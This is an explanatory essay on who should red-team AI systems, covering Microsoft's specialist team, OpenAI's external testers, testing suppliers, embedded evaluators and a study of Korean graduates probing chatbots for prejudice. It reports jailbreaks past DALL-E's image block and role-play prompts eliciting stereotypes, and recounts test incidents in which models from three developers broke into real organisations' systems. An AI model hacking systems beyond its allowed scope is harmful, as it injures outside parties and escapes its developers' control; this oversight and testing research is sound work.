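Bullwinkel and colleagues also report a result that complicates the case for hiring people who speak many languages. They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The later stage of training, which includes teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, had used only English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. However, models have plenty of written text to learn from in all four languages. In the operation that ended with the theft of private user data, the testers began with prompts in languages that have little written text. Native speakers may therefore be more useful for testing in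 Mongolian or Telugu than in Dutch. A test of refusals also does not show whether a model would recognise a *jeonse* fraud.

Emotional intelligence matters when no rule settles whether a reply is acceptable. A tester has to consider how the reply would come across to different people and whether it makes her uncomfortable. Microsoft holds that only people can fully assess the range of conversations that users might have with an AI system. This is a reason to have people read the replies, but it doesn't show which people should do it, since a security engineer may have more emotional intelligence than a psychologist.

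All three arguments are stronger reasons to use people alongside software than to employ specialists permanently. A permanent specialist matters most where the engineers don't realise they need help, as with the landlord's message.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, suggests that training outside computing can also help with the attacks themselves. In Microsoft Research's 2025 podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she recalls that cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces thought) first helped her approach hacking AI. She saw openings for manipulation in chat systems, and used the mental shortcuts people rely on as a rough guide to a model's weak spots. This is one person's recollection, and Fabian and Rosenblatt think security staff who are used to deceiving people have a similar advantage.

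### A chatbot and a user in distress

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations, one of which tested how a chatbot responds to a distressed user. In conversations of several turns, the testers played users who, for example, expressed depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm. They worried that a model with poor safety training could damage such a person's mental health.

Siva Kumar adds milder situations in his SC Media column, such as a user whose pet has died or who feels unwell. He wants people experienced in simulating real human behavior to run these tests, because otherwise a product might deepen someone's distress or give bad medical advice. He also thinks the industry handles security failures better than psychological and social ones, partly because it has dealt with security failures for longer.

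A clinical psychologist could help test the health assistant for failures that an engineer might miss. An engineer asked to play a suicidal patient would probably type that he wanted to die. If the assistant replied with sympathy and the number of a crisis line, he would record a pass. But many people in danger are less direct. A patient might mention, between two questions about her prescription, that she has found a new home for her dog and wants to thank the nurses for everything. The psychologist would recognise a possible farewell and could write such a patient into the test. If the assistant replied that it was lovely news about the dog, she would report a serious failure, even though the engineer might consider the answer warm and polite.

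She could also spot the opposite mistake, where the assistant gives a crisis number to everyone who sounds sad. A man grieving for his wife may feel brushed off and stop mentioning how he feels. Stricter safety rules would make this worse, so the engineers need someone who can judge when a warning is appropriate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give no results for the operation, so readers can't tell whether Microsoft's testers found anything of this kind, how often the chatbot responded badly, or whether Microsoft changed it. Experts were helping to write guidelines for red teams that test for such harms, but the paper doesn't identify them as members of Microsoft's team. Their involvement suggests that Microsoft thought its testers needed expert help, though it is weaker evidence for employing the experts full time.

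Guidelines might reduce the need to hire specialists, since two or three psychologists could write them once for dozens of testers to follow. But testers may stick to the examples they are given. If the guidelines mention a patient who gives away her dog, testers will check for that and may overlook a patient who suddenly pays all his debts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that testers who judge these conversations may see a lot of disturbing material, and they recommend that teams let members step away when necessary and support their mental health. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues still treated this as an unsolved problem in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), and organised a workshop on how to expand AI red teaming without neglecting the expertise and well-being of the people who do it. One of the organisers had also worked on Microsoft's paper.

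### Specialists at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

The jobs Anthropic and Meta have advertised are also for specialists, but mostly in computing, so they cover a narrower range of fields than Microsoft's lists.

OpenAI's biosafety post is closer to what Microsoft describes. The specialist helps shape the test questions, which addresses the objection that an expert brought in at the end sees only what the engineers thought to ask. But the post covers only one group of dangers, and a biologist is no better prepared than an engineer for the case of the patient with the dog.

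This evidence is not enough to rank the companies' teams, because job advertisements reveal little about who is already on a team. CSO Online names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies with dedicated AI red teams, but describes only Microsoft's staff in any detail.

### How many specialists there are, and what they can cover

Outsiders cannot tell how much specialist testing Microsoft does. El País reports that the company gives no figure for the team's size, and one person could account for more than one entry on the published lists.

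This could have happened with Westerhoff, who studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale and later worked in national security. Ray's list of additions to the team includes a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, and Westerhoff would fit either description. Ray may well have meant two other people. But "neuroscientist" suggests someone who does brain research, and a reader can't tell whether the person Ray meant has done that or only has a degree in the subject.

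The job titles are also very broad. Siva Kumar's column mentions social psychology, the study of how people influence one another. A social psychologist could help test whether a chatbot manipulates its users, but may never have treated a suicidal patient. Similarly, an expert in biological weapons may be unable to judge an answer about radioactive material. A company that hires one person from each field will still have large gaps in expertise within most of those fields.

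Time is another limit. If one psychologist spent two weeks on each product, she could test about 25 a year. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024, which would have taken her about four years. Many of those products may not have needed her, since a tool that summarises spreadsheets is unlikely to attract people in despair. But someone has to choose which ones she tests, and if that person is an engineer, the team again depends on an engineer to notice the risk.

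The language figures have similar problems. Ray, Siva Kumar and El País all give 17 languages, in accounts that span 20 months. The team's languages may not have changed in that time, or Microsoft may have kept repeating an old count. The accounts also don't give the number of team members who speak each language, so readers can't tell whether testing in Telugu, for example, would stop when one person is away.

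A specialist's finding also has to get through several stages before it changes a product. According to Ray, the red team passes each problem to a separate measurement team, which works out how serious it is, and other staff then deal with it. Westerhoff compares the red team to a car's indicator light, with others doing the full inspection and repair. A measurement team can easily count how often a chatbot uses a racial slur, but counting missed farewells would be much harder because a psychologist might have to read every conversation. So a company could hire excellent specialists and still fix mainly the problems that are easy to measure.

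### Microsoft's appeal for outside help

In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance, a programme that funds 18 university laboratories on six continents and recruits specialists to take part in tests. The company argued that many of the highest-risk failures call for specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate.

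Siva Kumar used his Korean examples to explain why Microsoft was funding universities around the world, including KAIST in South Korea. El País had reported in March that the team's languages included Korean dialects, but Microsoft would have less need of a Korean laboratory if speaking the language were enough. The company's admission that it needs outside help carries some weight because it had spent at least two years publicising the range of its own staff, although any company launching such a programme has reason to emphasise the need for it.

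This weakens the claim that a company can employ everyone it needs, but the company still has reason to keep specialists on staff. The university gifts come without conditions, so Microsoft can't direct the recipients to test its next product. When a laboratory reports a danger, someone inside the company has to recognise that it matters and persuade the engineers to act. Ideally, someone who understands *jeonse* would handle a warning about *jeonse* fraud.

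## The view that outside specialists and contractors should do much of the testing

A company that can't justify employing a virologist permanently can hire one for two weeks. OpenAI has used outside testers on its major releases since 2022. More than 100 of them tested GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, between early March and late June 2024. They had backgrounds in 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, while Microsoft reports 17 languages for its permanent team.

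Supporters of outside testing argue that a company can choose different people for each product, and so draw on more kinds of knowledge than it could keep on staff. They also expect outsiders to be more independent, since their careers don't depend on the product's launch. But the company usually chooses the testers, pays them, decides what they see and approves what they publish, so it can easily gain the wider knowledge without the independence.

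### OpenAI's method in 2024

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI organised external red teaming up to November 2024 and give four purposes for it. The first is to discover new risks. GPT-4o's testers, for example, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. The second is to test existing safeguards. Testers got past the block on sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the company strengthened it before release. The third is to bring in expertise, such as that of the scientists who judged how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments. The fourth is to provide independent assessment, which Ahmad and colleagues expect to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

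The work starts with a list of risks. OpenAI's staff usually write the first version, because they have seen early test results and know what the new model is likely to do better. Ideally each entry answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the health assistant, one entry might be a fatal overdose in patients with arthritis, caused by the model's mistake. Another might be a criminal stealing any patient's test results. The company would need a pharmacist to test for the first and a security engineer to test for the second, so the list largely determines whom it hires. The testers can then add to the list or make it more specific.

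OpenAI chose very different groups for GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it put more weight on experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures portray people. A chemist who was valuable on GPT-4 would probably have had little to do on DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues add that the ideal group may also vary by education, gender, age, location and language. They don't report giving one model to two differently composed groups, so it is unclear how many more faults OpenAI found by matching people to products.

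The company then decides which version of the model the testers will see. Testing an early version without safeguards helps show what risks the model itself poses, but safety training will make some of the findings out of date. The public product has all its safeguards, but people are already using it. A pharmacist who tested the health assistant early might report a wrong dose that later training would have corrected anyway. If she tested it after release, she might find the methotrexate timetable only after a patient had followed it.

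Some testers get a set topic, an imagined attacker and a fixed format for their findings. Others get a description of the model and freedom to explore, which suits a search for risks that nobody has listed. Testers can run thousands of prompts through a programming interface, or use the ordinary app to see what users will see. GPT-4o's testers used an internal tool for three phases and the iPhone app for the fourth. Testers typically record the prompt, the reply, the type of problem, its seriousness and their reasons for that rating.

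Finally, OpenAI turns findings into repeatable tests. Its staff first decide whether an existing company rule covers the reply. If none does, they may write one or change how the model should behave. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' in selected areas. It then used GPT-4 again to check that the system either refused each request or rewrote it safely before producing a picture.

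This last step partly answers the objection that outsiders take their knowledge with them when the contract ends. The hospital's pharmacist could leave behind 500 variations on her question about a simpler timetable, and software could run them on every new version of the assistant. But all 500 would test for roughly the kind of mistake she had already imagined, so she or another pharmacist would have to write new questions when a new drug posed a different danger.

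Ahmad and colleagues also describe other drawbacks. Outside testing takes a lot of time and money, and smaller companies may not be able to afford it at scale. Testers who learn a new way around a model's safeguards could leak it. Academics and business owners who see a model early may gain an unfair lead over their competitors. As models improve, testers also need to know more to judge the answers, which makes suitable people harder to find. OpenAI still uses internal teams to prepare for outside testing, and to do the testing themselves where legal problems or trade secrets rule out outside testers.

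### Outside testers in OpenAI's later releases

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes three kinds of work that outsiders do for the company besides red teaming, including independently testing what a model can do and reviewing the company's methods. For example, OpenAI retrained its openly available gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous a criminal could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise it instead, and changed the procedure as a result.

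Subject specialists do the remaining kind of work, which OpenAI calls expert probing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel worked through biological scenarios of its own design, using a version of the model that answers any request. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards. This matters when a company advertises "external testing", because a biologist who rates a model's usefulness hasn't necessarily tried to get past its safeguards.

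OpenAI's 2026 system cards, which describe each model's testing, show outsiders working alongside a great deal of automation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists external red-teaming campaigns and a test of the model's cyber safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but they were trying the model on real work rather than attacking it.

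For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that "expert humans and external testers" looked for gaps. It also reports using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. In the same passage, OpenAI gives no figure for the hours people worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that internal and external testers tried to jailbreak the model. OpenAI compared Astra with older models using a fixed set of attacks written by software. Gray Swan, an outside company that develops automated attack tools, helped test Astra's resistance to prompt injection. An "external" test in 2026 may therefore consist largely of one company's software attacking another's. The 2024 account is thus a poor guide to how much of the work people still do, although its reasons for choosing particular people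 still apply.

### What the suppliers sell

Developers can buy testing from several kinds of supplier, which differ in whom they provide and what they charge for. Their rates are mostly private. OpenAI's 2025 post mentions direct payment and free use of its models, but gives no amounts. In November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026*, a comparison based on suppliers' own information, found published prices for only one of six commercial platforms, Enkrypt AI.

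| Supplier | What it sells | Main buyers | Terms and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | Judgement in one field, such as virology or law | AI developers | Fee or free model use at OpenAI |
| Specialist evaluation organisations | Tests that their own researchers design and run, with a report | AI developers | Confidentiality agreement; some decline payment |
| Security consultancies | Authorised break-ins and searches for software flaws | Any company with software | Fee under a contract |
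| Bug bounty platforms | Access to many independent hackers | Any company with software | Client sets the scope and pays for accepted findings |
| Data-labelling companies | Staff who write prompts or grade replies by following instructions | AI developers | Fee under a contract |
| Crowdwork marketplaces | Many people, mostly without specialist training | Developers and researchers | Pay by the task or the hour |
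| Testing software companies | Programs that run and score attacks | Companies building products on AI models | Some tools free; Enkrypt AI's paid plans cost $149 or $1,499 a month |

How outside testers are paid affects what they find. A hacker on a bounty platform such as HackerOne earns nothing in a week when he finds no flaws, so he has good reason to look for failures he can prove quickly, such as a way to open another patient's record. He may have less reason to test whether a chatbot misses a suicidal patient's farewell, because the client's staff could argue for weeks about whether the reply was wrong.

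Data-labelling staff can grade thousands of replies, but only against the instructions they receive. Ahmad and colleagues note that a labelling interface steers testers into specific tasks and yields tidier data, while an ordinary chat window encourages exploration.

Specialist evaluation organisations have more freedom, but each covers a narrow field. OpenAI listed its outside testers for the o3 model in a survey of AI companies (Future of Life Institute, 2025). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measured how well the model could work on its own. Apollo Research tested whether it would deceive people or scheme against them, and Pattern Labs tested its hacking ability. The US and UK government institutes also tested it, including for biological risks.

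Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as an outside specialist. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can use a result like that to decide how tightly to restrict a model, but not to judge the quality of its medical advice.

### When a developer buys a testing company

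In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications and scores the results. OpenAI said more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used the product, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. The price is not public. A 2025 investment round had valued Promptfoo at about $85.5 million, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). By November the company was part of OpenAI.

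Neither Techzine nor RTTNews mentions OpenAI as an earlier Promptfoo customer, so OpenAI may not have relied on the company for testing before buying it. The purchase still creates a conflict of interest, because businesses use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has promised to keep supporting the open-source version, whose code anyone can inspect, which reduces the risk of hidden favouritism. But a hospital choosing a model for its health assistant probably wouldn't have anyone free to read the code.

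The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and repairs flaws in open-source programs. A developer that bought such a firm would gain skilled security staff as well as software, and its competitors would have one fewer outside firm to hire. Security companies are buying testing businesses too. Agent Security Index lists SPLX under the security company Zscaler and includes a pending deal between CrowdStrike and Dreadnode.

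### The incidents involving Irregular

In the summer of 2026, models from three developers got into real organisations' computer systems during tests that involved Irregular. The company, based in Tel Aviv and founded in 2023, runs simulations to find out whether models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to attack only imaginary targets, but the test environments were connected to the internet.

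Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of what it called "a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us". Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

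OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August and attributed it to a misconfigured test environment. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, OpenAI's models had been undergoing the same Irregular test as Anthropic's. Meta followed a day later with the bluntest account of the three. Its spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for letting the Muse Spark 1.1 model reach the internet, where it broke into another company's service. Meta also said it learned of the incident from Irregular.

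Irregular confirmed that Meta's case had the same cause as the cases Anthropic had disclosed. It said that no model had broken out of a secured environment, that there were "no current open issues", and that it was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely. Martin (2026) asked whether the problem had affected other clients, and a spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and gave no further details (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

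Anthropic shared the blame in its statement, and Meta did not. Both companies and Irregular had an interest in how the public divided it. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Whoever made the original mistake, the incidents weaken the idea that a developer can leave this kind of testing to a contractor. A security engineer at the developer needed to check whether the test environment was isolated before a powerful model went into it. The hospital should likewise check what a contractor's practice copy of the health assistant connects to.

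The cases also show a risk of relying on few suppliers. If each developer had built its own test environment, one might still have made this mistake, but the same fault would have been much less likely to affect all three. An advantage of using one firm is that a shared test makes the developers' models easier to compare.

### Confidentiality, payment and access

OpenAI's outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company published extracts from its contracts in November 2025. Under one extract, confidential information includes anything an unreleased model produces and anything the tester discovers by using it. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. Under another extract, the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

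OpenAI says it reviews testers' drafts to protect confidential material and check facts, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Readers of these reports can't tell how many drafts the company refused or what it removed from the others. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish freely about tests they run after a model's release. This helps guard against suppression, but not if a fault was in an earlier version or if finding it required access that the public never gets. OpenAI also has the final say on what its system cards include, although it shows testers its summaries of their work first.

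The company offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and states that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but firms still want to be hired again, and even assessors who decline the money need the company's permission to see its next unreleased model. A developer could punish an unwelcome report by choosing a different assessor next time.

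Some evidence suggests that outsiders criticise companies anyway. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR's objections included weak reasoning and a staff survey too small to support much. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the critical review didn't end the relationship. But this is one case involving a well-known nonprofit, so it is weak evidence of how a small contractor with a single large client would behave.

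Limited access can weaken a test even when nobody interferes with the report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access testers had to o3 was more than two weeks, where the next option on the list of answers was more than three weeks. It let testers run more queries than ordinary customers but still capped the number. Suppose a fault in the health assistant appears in one conversation in 10,000. With a two-week limit and a cap of 1,000 conversations a day, a tester would have only about a 75 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and would probably see it no more than twice.

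### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedding outsiders in the company for weeks or months is supposed to reduce these problems. The idea gained support after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day.

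OpenAI had already tried a limited version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had repaired, but they hadn't checked the repairs.

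Anthropic was the first of the two to act on the September pledges. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few preset categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

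OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the company's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, along with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The terms differ between the four. Apollo's are among the best documented because thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic. A dash means the detail is not known.

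| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 |
| Length | – | 4 months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, with listed exceptions | Approved staff; assessors may ask for others |
| Company's power over reports | Can remove information in narrow categories set in advance | Can request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
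| Findings from staff conversations | – | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
| Commenting on removals | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect the conclusions |

Several researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with staff because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Lama Ahmad, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and now leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances,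 described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and decides which staff they can question. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the terms thezvi quotes support part of the criticism. An assessor who needs the company's confirmation before reporting what an employee told him can't follow up a rumour as freely as an employee could, let alone print it as a journalist could. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

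Anthropic's terms are stronger on paper, but its power to remove information could still matter a lot. METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving from 12 August to 29 October, under a separate agreement that began before the pledge. It concluded that they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that "we redacted a lot" and argued that the details could help others to speed up as well. His reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't see most of the best evidence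 behind it.

Outside teams are also limited by their size. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

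METR has a team inside Anthropic, is to carry out two assessments at OpenAI, and published three reviews of the two companies between 20 October and 5 November. Its growing experience should make it better at the work. But because it reviews both companies, a mistake in its methods or a gap in its staff's knowledge could affect the public's view of both.

The embedded teams' work mostly requires knowledge of machine learning. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, while Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. These assignments don't cover medical errors, such as a wrong dose of methotrexate, or fraud, such as a fake letter to a tenant in Seoul.

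Subject specialists usually work on weaker terms. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels, and SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological threats, is at the lowest. It does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, even though Anthropic lists freedom to publish among the four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models. A pharmacist hired for two weeks under a contract like OpenAI's would also need permission to publish what she learned from an unreleased model. If the company disagreed with her about how dangerous an answer was, she might be unable to warn anyone else until the model was on sale.

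## The view that people exposed to the harms should be among the testers

A pharmacist can judge whether the health assistant's advice about a dose is safe, but she may know little about how hospital staff treat the patient who takes it. Suppose a man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain, asks the assistant to tell the clinic that his usual tablets aren't working. The assistant writes that he is requesting stronger opioids. The drug and the dose are right, so the pharmacist sees nothing wrong. Another sickle cell patient might object at once, because nurses have taken him for an addict after reading notes like that.

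Some researchers want people with lived experience to test AI systems alongside engineers and specialists. Lived experience means knowledge that comes from belonging to a group that a harm affects. Their argument is about power as well as skill, because testers help decide which of a system's replies count as harmful.

### How company staff come to define harm

AI companies readily accept that their models will sometimes produce harmful content, but Gillespie and colleagues observe that they much more rarely explain how they decide what is harmful, or whether their own teams are the right people to judge. Early red teams had to write their own lists of harms while colleagues were already building the products. For GPT-4, OpenAI's staff started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, tested those, and adjusted as they went. This method may miss harms that nobody on the staff thinks of.

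Social media companies had the same problem when they first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge posts, often by gut feeling. These employees were a much narrower group than the users, and the companies often underestimated the harm done to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat the mistake unless they involve more people. They add that even employees who understand a harm may be unable to refuse a task or raise a concern in public, because they work for the company.

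The comparison is persuasive about blind spots, but it doesn't explain why the social media companies did so little. Their staff may not have known how bad the abuse was, or may have known and decided that acting on it would cost too much. Testers from the affected groups would help in the first case but would make little difference in the second.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. The researchers ask who defines bad behaviour in a red-teaming exercise, and whether the organiser is protecting the public or using it as a resource. They want red teams to examine the company that builds a model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's replies. In the hospital,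 someone would then ask whether software should be writing to nurses about pain relief at all, a question that testers cannot raise if their only job is to provoke bad replies.

This suggests involving affected people before any testing starts. *Reality Check*, a position paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), recommends consulting people outside the developer throughout a project. It cites a process from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that begins by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. The sickle cell patients would then help write the hospital's list of risks.

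### Noticing more, having a right to take part, and making results credible

People who hold this view make three claims that are easy to confuse but need different support: that affected people notice more faults, that they have a right to take part, and that their presence makes the results more credible.

Only a comparison can show that affected people notice more than other testers. Researchers would have to give both groups the same system, training and time. Someone who didn't know who had found each fault would then judge how serious it was. If sickle cell patients found ten serious faults in the health assistant and other testers found nine of the same ten, the hospital would gain little by recruiting patients to look for faults.

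The argument that exposed people have a right to be among the testers doesn't depend on how many faults they find. A patient might deserve a say in a system that describes him to his nurses even if a doctor could find every fault without him. This is a moral argument, and an opponent could answer that the patient already has a say through a patients' council or a regulator. But if he does have the right, testing the system for an afternoon hardly satisfies it, since the hospital can ignore whatever he finds.

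A survey could show whether the public trusts a test more when patients take part. Whether people should trust it depends on who chose the patients, whether the patients can publish their findings and what the hospital did about those findings. A hospital could choose patients who are friendly to it, ignore what they found and still publicize their involvement.

### Korean graduates who tested chatbots for prejudice against them

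The most detailed study of affected people as testers is *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), whose participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and people who attended them can face prejudice when they look for a job or a spouse. The researchers chose this prejudice partly because many Koreans regard it as a fair judgement of merit, so outsiders may not recognise it as prejudice.

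The researchers advertised on two Korean online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and warned that the study might involve offensive content. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, seven showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, on a trauma questionnaire. The researchers excluded them and told them where to find counselling. Applicants also had to describe a time when the stereotype had upset them. Each of the 20 participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, about $15 to $19 an hour.

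Each participant began with a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red teaming, then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce replies prejudiced against *jibangdae* graduates, recording each attempt and rating the reply. Most chose ChatGPT. Participants could adapt six kinds of prompt template, whose examples dealt with unrelated subjects. They filled in questionnaires before and after the task, and each session ended with a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing.

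#### The attacks they devised

Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They often based the attacks on their own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods want only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to play such a parent interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate and then ringing a friend to talk about him. ChatGPT added its own insults, including that the tutor looked shabby. Another participant reused one idea with different characters, such as a friend giving advice before a blind date and a senior manager awaiting a new recruit.

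Asking the model to play a prejudiced person worked in 26 of 37 attempts. A company might reply that a model does nothing wrong by playing such a role on request. Some participants had similar doubts, and sometimes called a reply ambiguous because their own prompt had practically dictated the stereotype.

Other replies are better evidence for the value of lived experience. In some, the model treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the graduate to overcome it through his own efforts. Participants consistently rated these replies as harmful, but an outsider might have read them as encouragement.

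The study can't show that outsiders would have missed such replies, because none took part. For the same reason, it can't confirm one participant's statement that people without the experience "can't ask deeper questions". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control condition and call for direct comparisons between testers inside and outside a group. Another limitation is that the participants judged whether their own attempts had succeeded. Experiments that match testers to the groups concerned can test the claim better.

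#### What it cost them and what they gained

The table shows how participants' questionnaire scores changed over the 45-minute task. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so a value near 1 is large. A dash means the figure is not known.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
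| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

The rises in distress and negative feelings are very unlikely to be chance. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, since it only just passed the usual statistical threshold and the researchers tested several measures at once. The study had no control group, so they couldn't tell how much of the distress came from participants reading insults about themselves. Some of it may have come from reading insults of any kind, or from hard work, since participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10.

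Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a tendency to accept what the chatbot said about them. Another participant, not one of the five, said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because it has learned from what so many people wrote, and this made its insults harder to dismiss than a stranger's.

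In the interviews, though, most participants were positive about the experience. They took pride in a successful attack, became more sceptical of chatbots and felt they were protecting others like themselves. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes. These benefits are somewhat uncertain, because participants described them to the researchers who had run the session, and the questionnaires showed no rise in positive feelings. The researchers didn't follow participants over the long term, so they don't know whether the distress or the pride lasted.

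The researchers had good reason to screen out people with signs of trauma, but some of those people may have known the most about the harm. A company that repeated the exercise without the screening might find more faults but would probably hurt more people. The screening may also have kept the distress scores lower than they would be in a less careful exercise.

### The public exercise at DEF CON in 2023

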